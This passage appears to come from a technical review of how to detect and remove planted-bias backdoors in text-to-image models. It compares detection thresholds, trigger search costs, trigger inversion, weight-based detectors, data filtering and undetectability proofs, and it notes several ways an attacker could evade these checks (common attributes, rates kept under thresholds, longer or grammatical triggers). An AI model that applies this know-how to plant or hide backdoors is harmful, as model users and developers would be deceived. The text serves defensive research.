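The preprint sets τ at 0.6, but the conference supplement gives 0.3 as the default for all the main experiments. The experiments almost certainly used 0.3, since the supplement's results at 0.3 match the published averages and its results at 0.6 are much worse.

| Threshold τ | F1 | Bias rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.4% | 18.2% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
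| 0.3 | 88.7% | 20.4% |
| 0.4 | 81.2% | 34.5% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 48.6% |
| 0.6 | 61.3% | 62.1% |

Cai and colleagues explain that a low threshold flags harmless details, while one of 0.4 or more misses backdoors such as the sleeve tattoo. Missing the tattoo is odd because, by their count, it appeared in about 90% of the tampered model's pictures. Few baristas should have one otherwise, so the difference should be far above 0.4. Either the vision-language model failed to detect the tattoo in many pictures, or the expected share was surprisingly high. Cai and colleagues define that share only as "the expected probability" and don't explain where the number comes from.

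The threshold matters even more for weaker backdoors. The next table applies both versions of the rule to the six biases that Naseh and colleagues measured on varied prompts. It uses the clean model's bias rate as the expected share, though an auditor would know that rate only with a clean copy of the model. The last column is the chance of passing the 0.3 rule with ten pictures, if the pictures are independent and the vision-language model labels them all correctly.

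| Planted attribute | Tampered − clean | Passes 0.6? | Passes 0.3? | Chance with 10 pictures (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned doctor | 0.808 − 0.182 = 0.626 | Yes | Yes | 99% |
| Female professor | 0.685 − 0.086 = 0.599 | No | Yes | 99% |
| Bald president, red tie | 0.646 − 0.120 = 0.526 | No | Yes | 90% |
| Einstein in a top hat | 0.474 − 0.069 = 0.405 | No | Yes | 78% |
| Yellow wall | 0.502 − 0.135 = 0.367 | No | Yes | 63% |
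| Old Chinese person | 0.688 − 0.439 = 0.249 | No | No | 35% |

At a threshold of 0.6, only the dark-skinned doctor passes, and the female professor misses by a tenth of a percentage point. At 0.3, five of the six pass, which is good for ten pictures per prompt. An auditor using the preprint's threshold would wrongly conclude that the method is nearly useless against moderate backdoors.

Neither rule flags the old Chinese person because the clean model already draws one so often. The difference between the observed and expected shares can't exceed 1 minus the expected share. At a threshold of 0.6, AutoDebias can't flag any attribute with an expected share of 40% or more, so it can't flag any gender bias if the expected split is even. At a threshold of 0.3, that cutoff rises to 70%.

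Without a clean copy, the auditor has to guess the expected share. If the guess for the old Chinese person is zero, the tampered model easily exceeds the rule's 0.3 threshold, but so does the clean one, at 43.9%. An attacker who knows the rule could also choose an attribute that is already common or keep the bias rate just below the threshold.

### Does the repair work?

AutoDebias also tries to remove the biases it finds by training the model further, using its list of biases and alternatives as a guide. In every third training step, the model generates images from the affected prompts, and a version of CLIP scores how well the images match the bias and the alternatives. The training then pushes the model towards the alternatives. The other steps use ordinary captioned images so that the model keeps its general abilities.

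Cai and colleagues had three vision-language models judge the result. The table gives the averages over all 17 biases, followed by three individual ones.

| Share of pictures with the planted attribute | Qwen 2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, before repair | 88.4% | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| Average, after repair | 11.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Red tie, after repair | 0.0% | 43.3% | 36.7% |
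| Dark skin, after repair | 6.7% | 20.0% | 43.3% |
| Fedora, after repair | 60.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% |

This is a large reduction, but the bias still appears in one picture out of five, which is too many to call "negligible levels", as the conference abstract does. A much simpler method, which trains the model to make pictures less similar to a description of the bias, reduced the averages to between 24.1% and 28.4%. It also requires knowing the bias, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what to remove.

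The judges disagree too much for the individual figures to be reliable. A red tie is easy to see, yet after the repair one judge detected it in no pictures and another in 43.3%. The judges disagreed even more about UCE, an existing concept-editing method that Cai and colleagues used as a comparison. After UCE edited the models, Llama detected the planted gender in 0% of pictures and Gemini in 95%, so at least one of them was badly wrong if they judged the same pictures.

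A lower rate is also not always better. Cai and colleagues count every reduction as an improvement, but a repair should aim for the clean model's rate. In the tests by Naseh and colleagues, clean Stable Diffusion 2 drew dark-skinned doctors in 18.2% of pictures. After the repair, the rate was 6.7% with Qwen as the judge, so the repaired model may draw fewer dark-skinned doctors than the original did. The prompts and judges differ, so this is only a warning sign. But the repair also seems to have replaced one strong gender skew with its opposite, since the planted gender appeared in about 8% to 10% of pictures according to all three judges.

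#### Repair needs detection

If AutoDebias doesn't list a bias, the repair has nothing to train against. The threshold results show how much this matters: raising τ from 0.3 to 0.6 left the average bias rate at 62.1% instead of 20.4%. If the biases that AutoDebias missed stayed at 90.1% and the ones it caught fell to 20.4%, the missed share was

(62.1 − 20.4) / (90.1 − 20.4) ≈ 0.60

or roughly six biases in ten.

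False alarms also do damage, because the repair then trains away harmless behavior. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the bias rate by only about 2 points, but a score that predicts how much people like the pictures fell from 0.656 to 0.584.

A developer can also retrain a suspect model on clean data without knowing what the bias is. Naseh and colleagues tried this with 5,000 to 50,000 clean samples on the models biased toward dark-skinned doctors and toward Einstein in a top hat. The bias rate fell as they added samples, but even with 50,000 it stayed above the clean model's rate.

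### When the defender knows the trigger but not the bias

The clustering test by Naseh and colleagues suits a defender who already suspects two words, such as "doctor" and "reading", and wants to know whether using them together has an unusual effect. If the backdoor adds a distinctive attribute, the 100 pictures generated from prompts containing both words should fall into one of the two groups.

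The percentages they report don't add up to 100% because they most likely give the share of each group that had the full trigger. On that reading, the figures for the doctor correspond exactly to whole numbers of pictures:

| | Tampered model, group 1 | Tampered model, group 2 | Clean model, group 1 | Clean model, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with both words | 27 | 73 | 46 | 54 |
| Pictures with "doctor" only | 69 | 31 | 62 | 38 |
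| Share with both words | 28.1% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 58.7% |

In the tampered model, 73 of the 100 pictures with the full trigger fell in one group, compared with 54 in the clean model. The 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the backdoor probably leaves a signal, but it could be quite small.

Even the clean model separates the two kinds of prompt a little, presumably because a doctor who is reading tends to have a book or a chart. A defender who sees a lopsided split therefore can't attribute it to a backdoor without running the same prompts on a clean copy. With a clean copy, comparing what the pictures show is far more efficient. The rate of dark-skinned doctors differs by about 63 percentage points between the two models, so 12 pictures from each would reliably reveal it. Detecting a gap of 19 points would take about 133 from each.

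For Einstein's top hat, the reported shares in the clean model are 39.2% and 37.9%. They can't both be below 50% if half of all the pictures came from prompts with the full trigger, so the result is probably a misprint and no conclusion can be drawn from it.

Clustering would be most useful for a bias that is hard to put into words. But it groups pictures by whatever differs most between them, which may be the room or the camera angle rather than the bias. For a defender who knows the trigger, showing ten pictures to a vision-language model, as AutoDebias does, looks like the better first step.

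### Biases and models outside the tests

All the biases in the AutoDebias benchmark have a fixed visual feature, but the mood biases of Huang and colleagues don't, so the count could miss them. Suppose ten gloomy pictures contain three frowns, three slumped figures, two dark rooms and two rainy windows. No single detail passes the 0.3 rule, even with an expected share of zero. AutoDebias would catch the bias only if the vision-language model labelled it "a sad mood". It may well do so, but nobody has published a test.

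Cai and colleagues also tested only Stable Diffusion 2, an old model. Detection should carry over to newer models because it needs only prompts and pictures. But if clean models produce less varied pictures, there would be more false alarms, as there would be with BlackMirror.

No other tool from 2026 appears to target planted bias, and none of the five attacks that Li and colleagues used to test NDDL plants a bias of this kind. The closest work is on natural bias. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* introduces a method that generates prompts to reveal biases that hand-made lists of prompts miss, including in models that someone has already tried to debias. The method could supply the prompts that AutoDebias lacks, but it concentrates on social attributes such as gender, race and age, so nothing would steer it towards a prompt that produces red ties.

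## Can an unknown trigger be found before the model is used?

A developer could find the bias toward a bald president in a red tie by trying every likely pair of trigger words. This search would cost more than most people could spend on checking a model, but a large company could afford it. Faster methods work on other kinds of backdoor, but no published study has tested them on a bias triggered by two ordinary words.

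### Trying every pair of words

Naseh and colleagues write that enumerating all the trigger combinations and generating many images for each is "not feasible". The cost is easy to estimate. Suppose the developer pairs 2,000 common nouns with 1,000 common verbs and generates 16 pictures per pair, which is enough to reveal the bald president if the clean model's rate is known. The search takes

2,000 × 1,000 × 16 = 32 million images

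Generating 32 million images at one second each would take about 370 days on one GPU, the type of chip that runs these models, or less than four days on 100 of them. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, this would cost about $18,000, more than a thousand times the cost of the attack. But OpenAI's image tools generate 4 billion images a week, or 32 million about every 80 minutes. So Naseh and colleagues are right about most people who download a model, but not about a large developer.

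#### What raises the cost

This estimate assumes the developer knows which attribute to look for. Checking every pair for 1,000 attributes requires 2 billion comparisons. Dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm among them raises the number of pictures needed per pair from 16 to about 103 from each model. Generating all 412 million pictures from the suspect model and a clean one would take about 4,800 GPU-days, not including labelling.

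A grid of nouns and verbs would also miss three of the six backdoors that Naseh and colleagues measured, because "Einstein" is a name, "Chinese" a nationality and "cinematic" an adjective. Pairing any two of 5,000 words gives 12.5 million pairs, and generating 16 pictures for each pair would take 2,300 GPU-days.

Adding one of 500 adjectives as a third trigger word increases the compute needed to search the original grid from 370 GPU-days to 185,000. It also makes the backdoor affect fewer images, because fewer users type the whole trigger. If the third word appears in 1% of prompts, adding it to a pair as rare as "president" with "writing" would mean the trigger affects about 11 of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images instead of 1,100.

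A trigger can be a grammatical pattern rather than particular words. Wang and colleagues list a backdoor that responds to the sequence article, noun, preposition, article, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "The dog on the sofa sleeps in sunlight" fits this pattern, so it should produce an image of a man hunting with a rifle. A search over word pairs would find this backdoor only if its prompts happened to have this structure.

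#### What lowers the cost

A single prompt with five nouns and five verbs covers 25 pairs, so 80,000 prompts would cover the original grid, and generating 16 pictures for each would take 15 GPU-days. The backdoor might respond less often to a prompt with so many words. If the bias rate fell from 64.6% to 30% and the clean rate stayed at 12%, the developer would need 106 pictures per prompt, or 98 GPU-days, which is still about a quarter of the original GPU time.

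Related words can shorten the search too, because the backdoor for "doctor" and "reading" also responded to words such as "nurse" and "studying". If testing one noun in three and one verb in three were enough, the original search would shrink to a ninth, or 41 GPU-days.

The developer could also test the nouns alone first, since many backdoors leak. In the tests by Naseh and colleagues, "president" alone raised the rate of bald presidents in red ties from 8.5% to 18.6%, and "doctor" alone raised the rate of dark-skinned doctors from 16.6% to 33.9%. The search for 1,000 attributes would then have two stages:

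1. Generate 651 pictures per noun from each model, and set a threshold that about 100 combinations of noun and attribute will pass by chance.
2. Pair the nouns that passed with all 1,000 verbs, and check only the attribute that raised the alarm, using 64 pictures per pair from each model.

Together the stages take about 15 million images, or 180 GPU-days instead of 4,800. The shortcut fails when part of a trigger has little effect on its own. "President" alone raised the rate of yellow walls only from 19.4% to 20.4%, so the first stage would almost certainly discard the word.

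Several of these searches need a clean model for comparison. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM* that anyone who has a clean model for the task could use it instead of the suspect one. The comparison makes most sense when the suspect model is a modified version that someone wants for its improvements. The original model is then the reference, and the developer can reuse its pictures to check every other modified version. Honest modifications also change the pictures, so a difference between the models is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

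### Calculating the trigger

Trigger inversion adjusts a candidate trigger step by step until the model behaves as a backdoored model would, rather than searching blindly. This works best when a small change to the trigger causes a small, measurable change in the model's behavior.

#### Patterns in the starting noise

Some backdoors in diffusion models have a trigger of this kind: a faint pattern in the starting noise that makes the model draw one fixed picture. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, recover such patterns. A backdoored model removes part of the pattern at each denoising step, so the noise it predicts contains a scaled copy of the pattern. Their method starts with a random pattern δ and adjusts it to minimise

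L = average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − λ_t·δ‖²

Here ε_θ is the noise that the model predicts at step t when the starting noise contains δ, and λ_t is how strongly the pattern should appear at that step. The gradient of L shows how to change each pixel of δ. If δ is the trigger, two different starting noises that contain it should lead to the same picture, and the method then uses this to refine the pattern.

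To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Truong and Le generate pictures with and without the recovered pattern. They flag the model if the pictures without the pattern differ from one another at least five times as much as those with it, or if the pattern looks too unlike ordinary noise. They tested the method on 200 backdoored and 100 clean models, most of which drew pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. It classified every model correctly when the triggers were simple, and was 82.7% to 98.8% accurate on harder ones, depending on the attack. Recovering each pattern took about 40 seconds.

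The method would not find the bald president backdoor, because the trigger is in the prompt and the pictures differ from one another. When Truong and Le gave their backdoors three target pictures instead of one, the accuracy of the similarity test alone fell to 66%. A planted bias is even harder to detect because it allows an endless variety of pictures.

#### Words in a prompt

Words are harder to recover than noise patterns because they are discrete. An algorithm can change a word's vector gradually, but the result may not correspond to any real word. Testing actual words avoids this problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the trigger. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has about 3.4 quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

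Li and colleagues developed their method for language models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. For each answer t, they give a candidate trigger z the score

J_t(z) = M_t(z) + λ·C_t(z)

M is low when adding z to prompts makes the model favour t over the correct answers. C is a penalty, weighted by λ, that is high when z changes the model's internal activity in the same direction as ordinary examples of t do. The search keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

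The penalty is necessary because ordinary words can have the same effect as a trigger. In a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the words that best turned reviews positive included "effective" and "proficient", while "seriously" ranked 830th without the penalty and second with it.

The method adds one token at a time to the 20 best candidates. On a task with seven possible answers, it detected 19 of 20 models with this trigger and wrongly flagged one of 10 clean models. It recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens. The search took about 23 hours for a small model with only two possible answers. A faster version that adjusts vectors took 20 minutes, but it doesn't recover the trigger words when it detects a backdoor.

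Adapting this to an image model would require a list of possible targets. A review is positive or negative, but a picture can contain almost anything. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem with backdoors in CLIP, which can compare an image with any text. It guesses the target before looking for the trigger, by distorting a set of images until CLIP makes mistakes and choosing the label whose frequency rises most. This method has no obvious equivalent for a planted bias, because a red tie isn't a mistake and no list of labels covers every possible attribute.

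Even if a developer guessed "bald", a search for words that make presidents bald would find "hairless" and "elderly" long before "writing". Li and colleagues found the same problem with film reviews. Subtracting the clean model's response to each word should remove most of these false matches. The penalty used by Li and colleagues may not be enough, since it failed on all 10 models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", whose words already suggest a positive review. A planted bias could go undetected in the same way if its trigger words already suggest the attribute.

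The need for two words together may be less of an obstacle. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) backdoored language models with triggers made of one to 10 pieces of text, all of which had to appear together. An existing inversion method proposed likely triggers, and the model's responses showed which ones worked. Another model then learned the trigger rule from these examples. For triggers of one or two pieces, it needed no more examples than when the examples were perfectly labelled. For triggers of 10 pieces, it usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

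These backdoors always produced the same sentence, so a single response showed whether a trigger worked. The bald president doesn't appear every time, even with the right trigger, and the clean model sometimes produces him too, so testing each guessed trigger would take several pictures.

### Reading the weights

A detector that examines only the model's weights needs neither a trigger nor any pictures. Most researchers studying such detectors look at LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that people share to customise a larger model.

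*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on image models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to identify adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material without generating any themselves. They tested the idea only on harmless adapters, using the apparent age of faces as a stand-in.

In their simplified model, an adapter changes a layer's weights by ΔW = γ·w·aᵀ. For an incoming signal x, the layer's output then changes by

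ΔW·x = γ(aᵀx)·w

Here γ is the strength of the change, a determines when the adapter acts, and w determines what it adds to the picture. In a backdoored adapter, a would encode the trigger and w the planted attribute, so a detector could read the attribute from w without knowing the trigger. Real adapters are more complicated, so Africa and colleagues extract the strongest output direction from each layer and train a simple classifier on these directions.

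The classifier had an AUROC of 97.6% on 957 adapters for seven kinds of subject, such as birds, textures and faces. Africa and colleagues then made 60 adapters that produced a certain age group only when the prompt contained a rare trigger. The AUROC for identifying the age group was 83%, compared with 100% for matching adapters without a trigger. They compare the 83% with a chance level of 33%, the accuracy of guessing among three groups. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, however, so the result is good but less impressive than they suggest.

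The classifier also separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. This may be weak evidence that it detects backdoors, because the researchers trained only the backdoored group with additional harmless pictures, and the classifier could have detected that difference instead.

The main limitation for planted bias is that someone must choose which attribute to look for and train example adapters that show it. When Africa and colleagues looked for unusual adapters without such examples, the AUROC for age was 49%, no better than guessing. They also didn't test changes to the text encoder, where some backdoors are. Someone checking a complete model could subtract the original weights and analyse the difference, but retraining a whole model changes its weights in more complicated ways than an adapter does.

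Tests on language models look better. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates 20 statistics for each adapter, including how strongly the adapter's weight changes concentrate in one direction. For each of three model families, the detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. A detector with a false-alarm rate of almost 6% could still produce no false alarms among 50 clean adapters. The test also used the same two triggers as the training examples, "cf" and "Important update:", so it doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new one.

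*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation, using simple measures of the size of the weight changes. But in the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the overall size of the changes was the weakest indicator, with an AUROC of 57% to 61% on its own. The two results suggest a backdoor's signature depends on how the attacker trained the adapter, so a detector that works perfectly on one collection of adapters could fail on another.

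### Checking the training data

A developer who collects pictures from the web can try to remove the poisoned ones before training. A common filter calculates the CLIP similarity between each picture and its caption and discards pairs that score below 0.3. This catches many older attacks, which use pictures with mismatched captions.

A filter that checks whether training images match their captions doesn't catch the planted biases, because the biased images match theirs. Naseh and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.33 for the image-caption pairs they generated. They kept only the pairs that scored above 0.3, about 78% of the total, so every pair they used would pass a filter with that cutoff.

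A stricter threshold would mainly raise the attacker's costs. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread of 0.03, a threshold of 0.36 would reject 84% of the pairs. The attacker would have to spend $50–75 to generate enough pictures to have 400 left, and the developer would probably lose many legitimate pictures.

Counting attributes should work much better. For each pair of words, the developer would calculate what share of the pictures with both words in their captions show an attribute. The table shows how that share would change if an attacker added 400 poisoned pictures, the number Naseh and colleagues used, to the LAION-400M collection.

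| Trigger words | Planted attribute | Existing pictures with both words | Of these, show the attribute | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, eating | old | 1,873 | 58 | 3.1% | 20.1% |
| president, writing | bald, red tie | 1,005 | 1 | 0.1% | 28.5% |
| doctor, reading | dark-skinned | 791 | 20 | 2.5% | 35.3% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 88 | 0 | 0% | 82.0% |
| professor, cinematic | female | 7 | 0 | 0% | 98.3% |

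A rare trigger is hard to find by generating pictures, but it stands out in the training data because most of the examples containing it are poisoned. In the largest test by Naseh and colleagues, 400 poisoned pictures in a set of 200,000 still produced a bias rate well above the clean model's. An attacker would probably need more than 400 to influence a model trained on a larger collection, and the additional pictures would make the trigger even easier to spot in the data.

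The developer would have to label every training picture once but wouldn't need to generate any pictures. Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on planted bias. It can't help people who download a model without its training data.

#### Retraining on clean data

In tests by Naseh and colleagues, retraining on 50,000 clean samples lowered the bias but didn't remove it, probably because too few samples contradicted the backdoor. "Doctor" and "reading" appear together in about one LAION-400M caption in 500,000, so a random sample of 50,000 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. The developer would need about 200 million random samples to collect 400 pictures of doctors reading. Someone who knew the trigger could select such pictures directly.

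### What the proofs of undetectability cover

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, though the proofs depend on what the tester can see.

If the tester sees only inputs and outputs, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce.

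If the tester also sees the weights, the proofs cover far fewer models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that both constructions for this case are limited to networks with one hidden layer. In one of these constructions, someone without the secret can produce misleading inputs at least as effective as the attacker's.

Later work extends these results:

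- Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cover larger networks and language models. Their method relies on a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works, which is still far too slow for practical use.
- Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, with some restrictions on the inputs and the other layers. The attacker has a secret change that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same. Even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably distinguish the tampered weights from honest ones.
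- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) turn to modern image classifiers.

None of this work proves that a bias in a text-to-image model is undetectable. The most important difference is that a planted bias needs a trigger that ordinary users type, whereas nobody would type a valid signature by accident. A 128-bit signature has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, compared with 2 million pairs in the grid of nouns and verbs. The bias must also appear often enough to influence people, so a modest number of pictures reveals it once somebody has found the right prompt.

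By contrast, Kaneko proves that if the rule separating triggers from other inputs is too hard for a defender to learn, an attacker can't plant the backdoor through the labels of poisoned training examples alone. Training the model on those examples is itself a way of learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the training and learn the same rule.

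Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

The attack by Naseh and colleagues also relies on poisoned examples, but Kaneko's proof concerns triggers that either work or don't. A bias that appears only some of the time would make the labels less reliable. If a share η of the labels is wrong, Kaneko's general bound multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2η)². The bald president is missing from 35.4% of pictures with the trigger, which gives a factor of about 12. The defender must also start with a representative set of prompts that activate the backdoor, and the proof includes no method for finding them.
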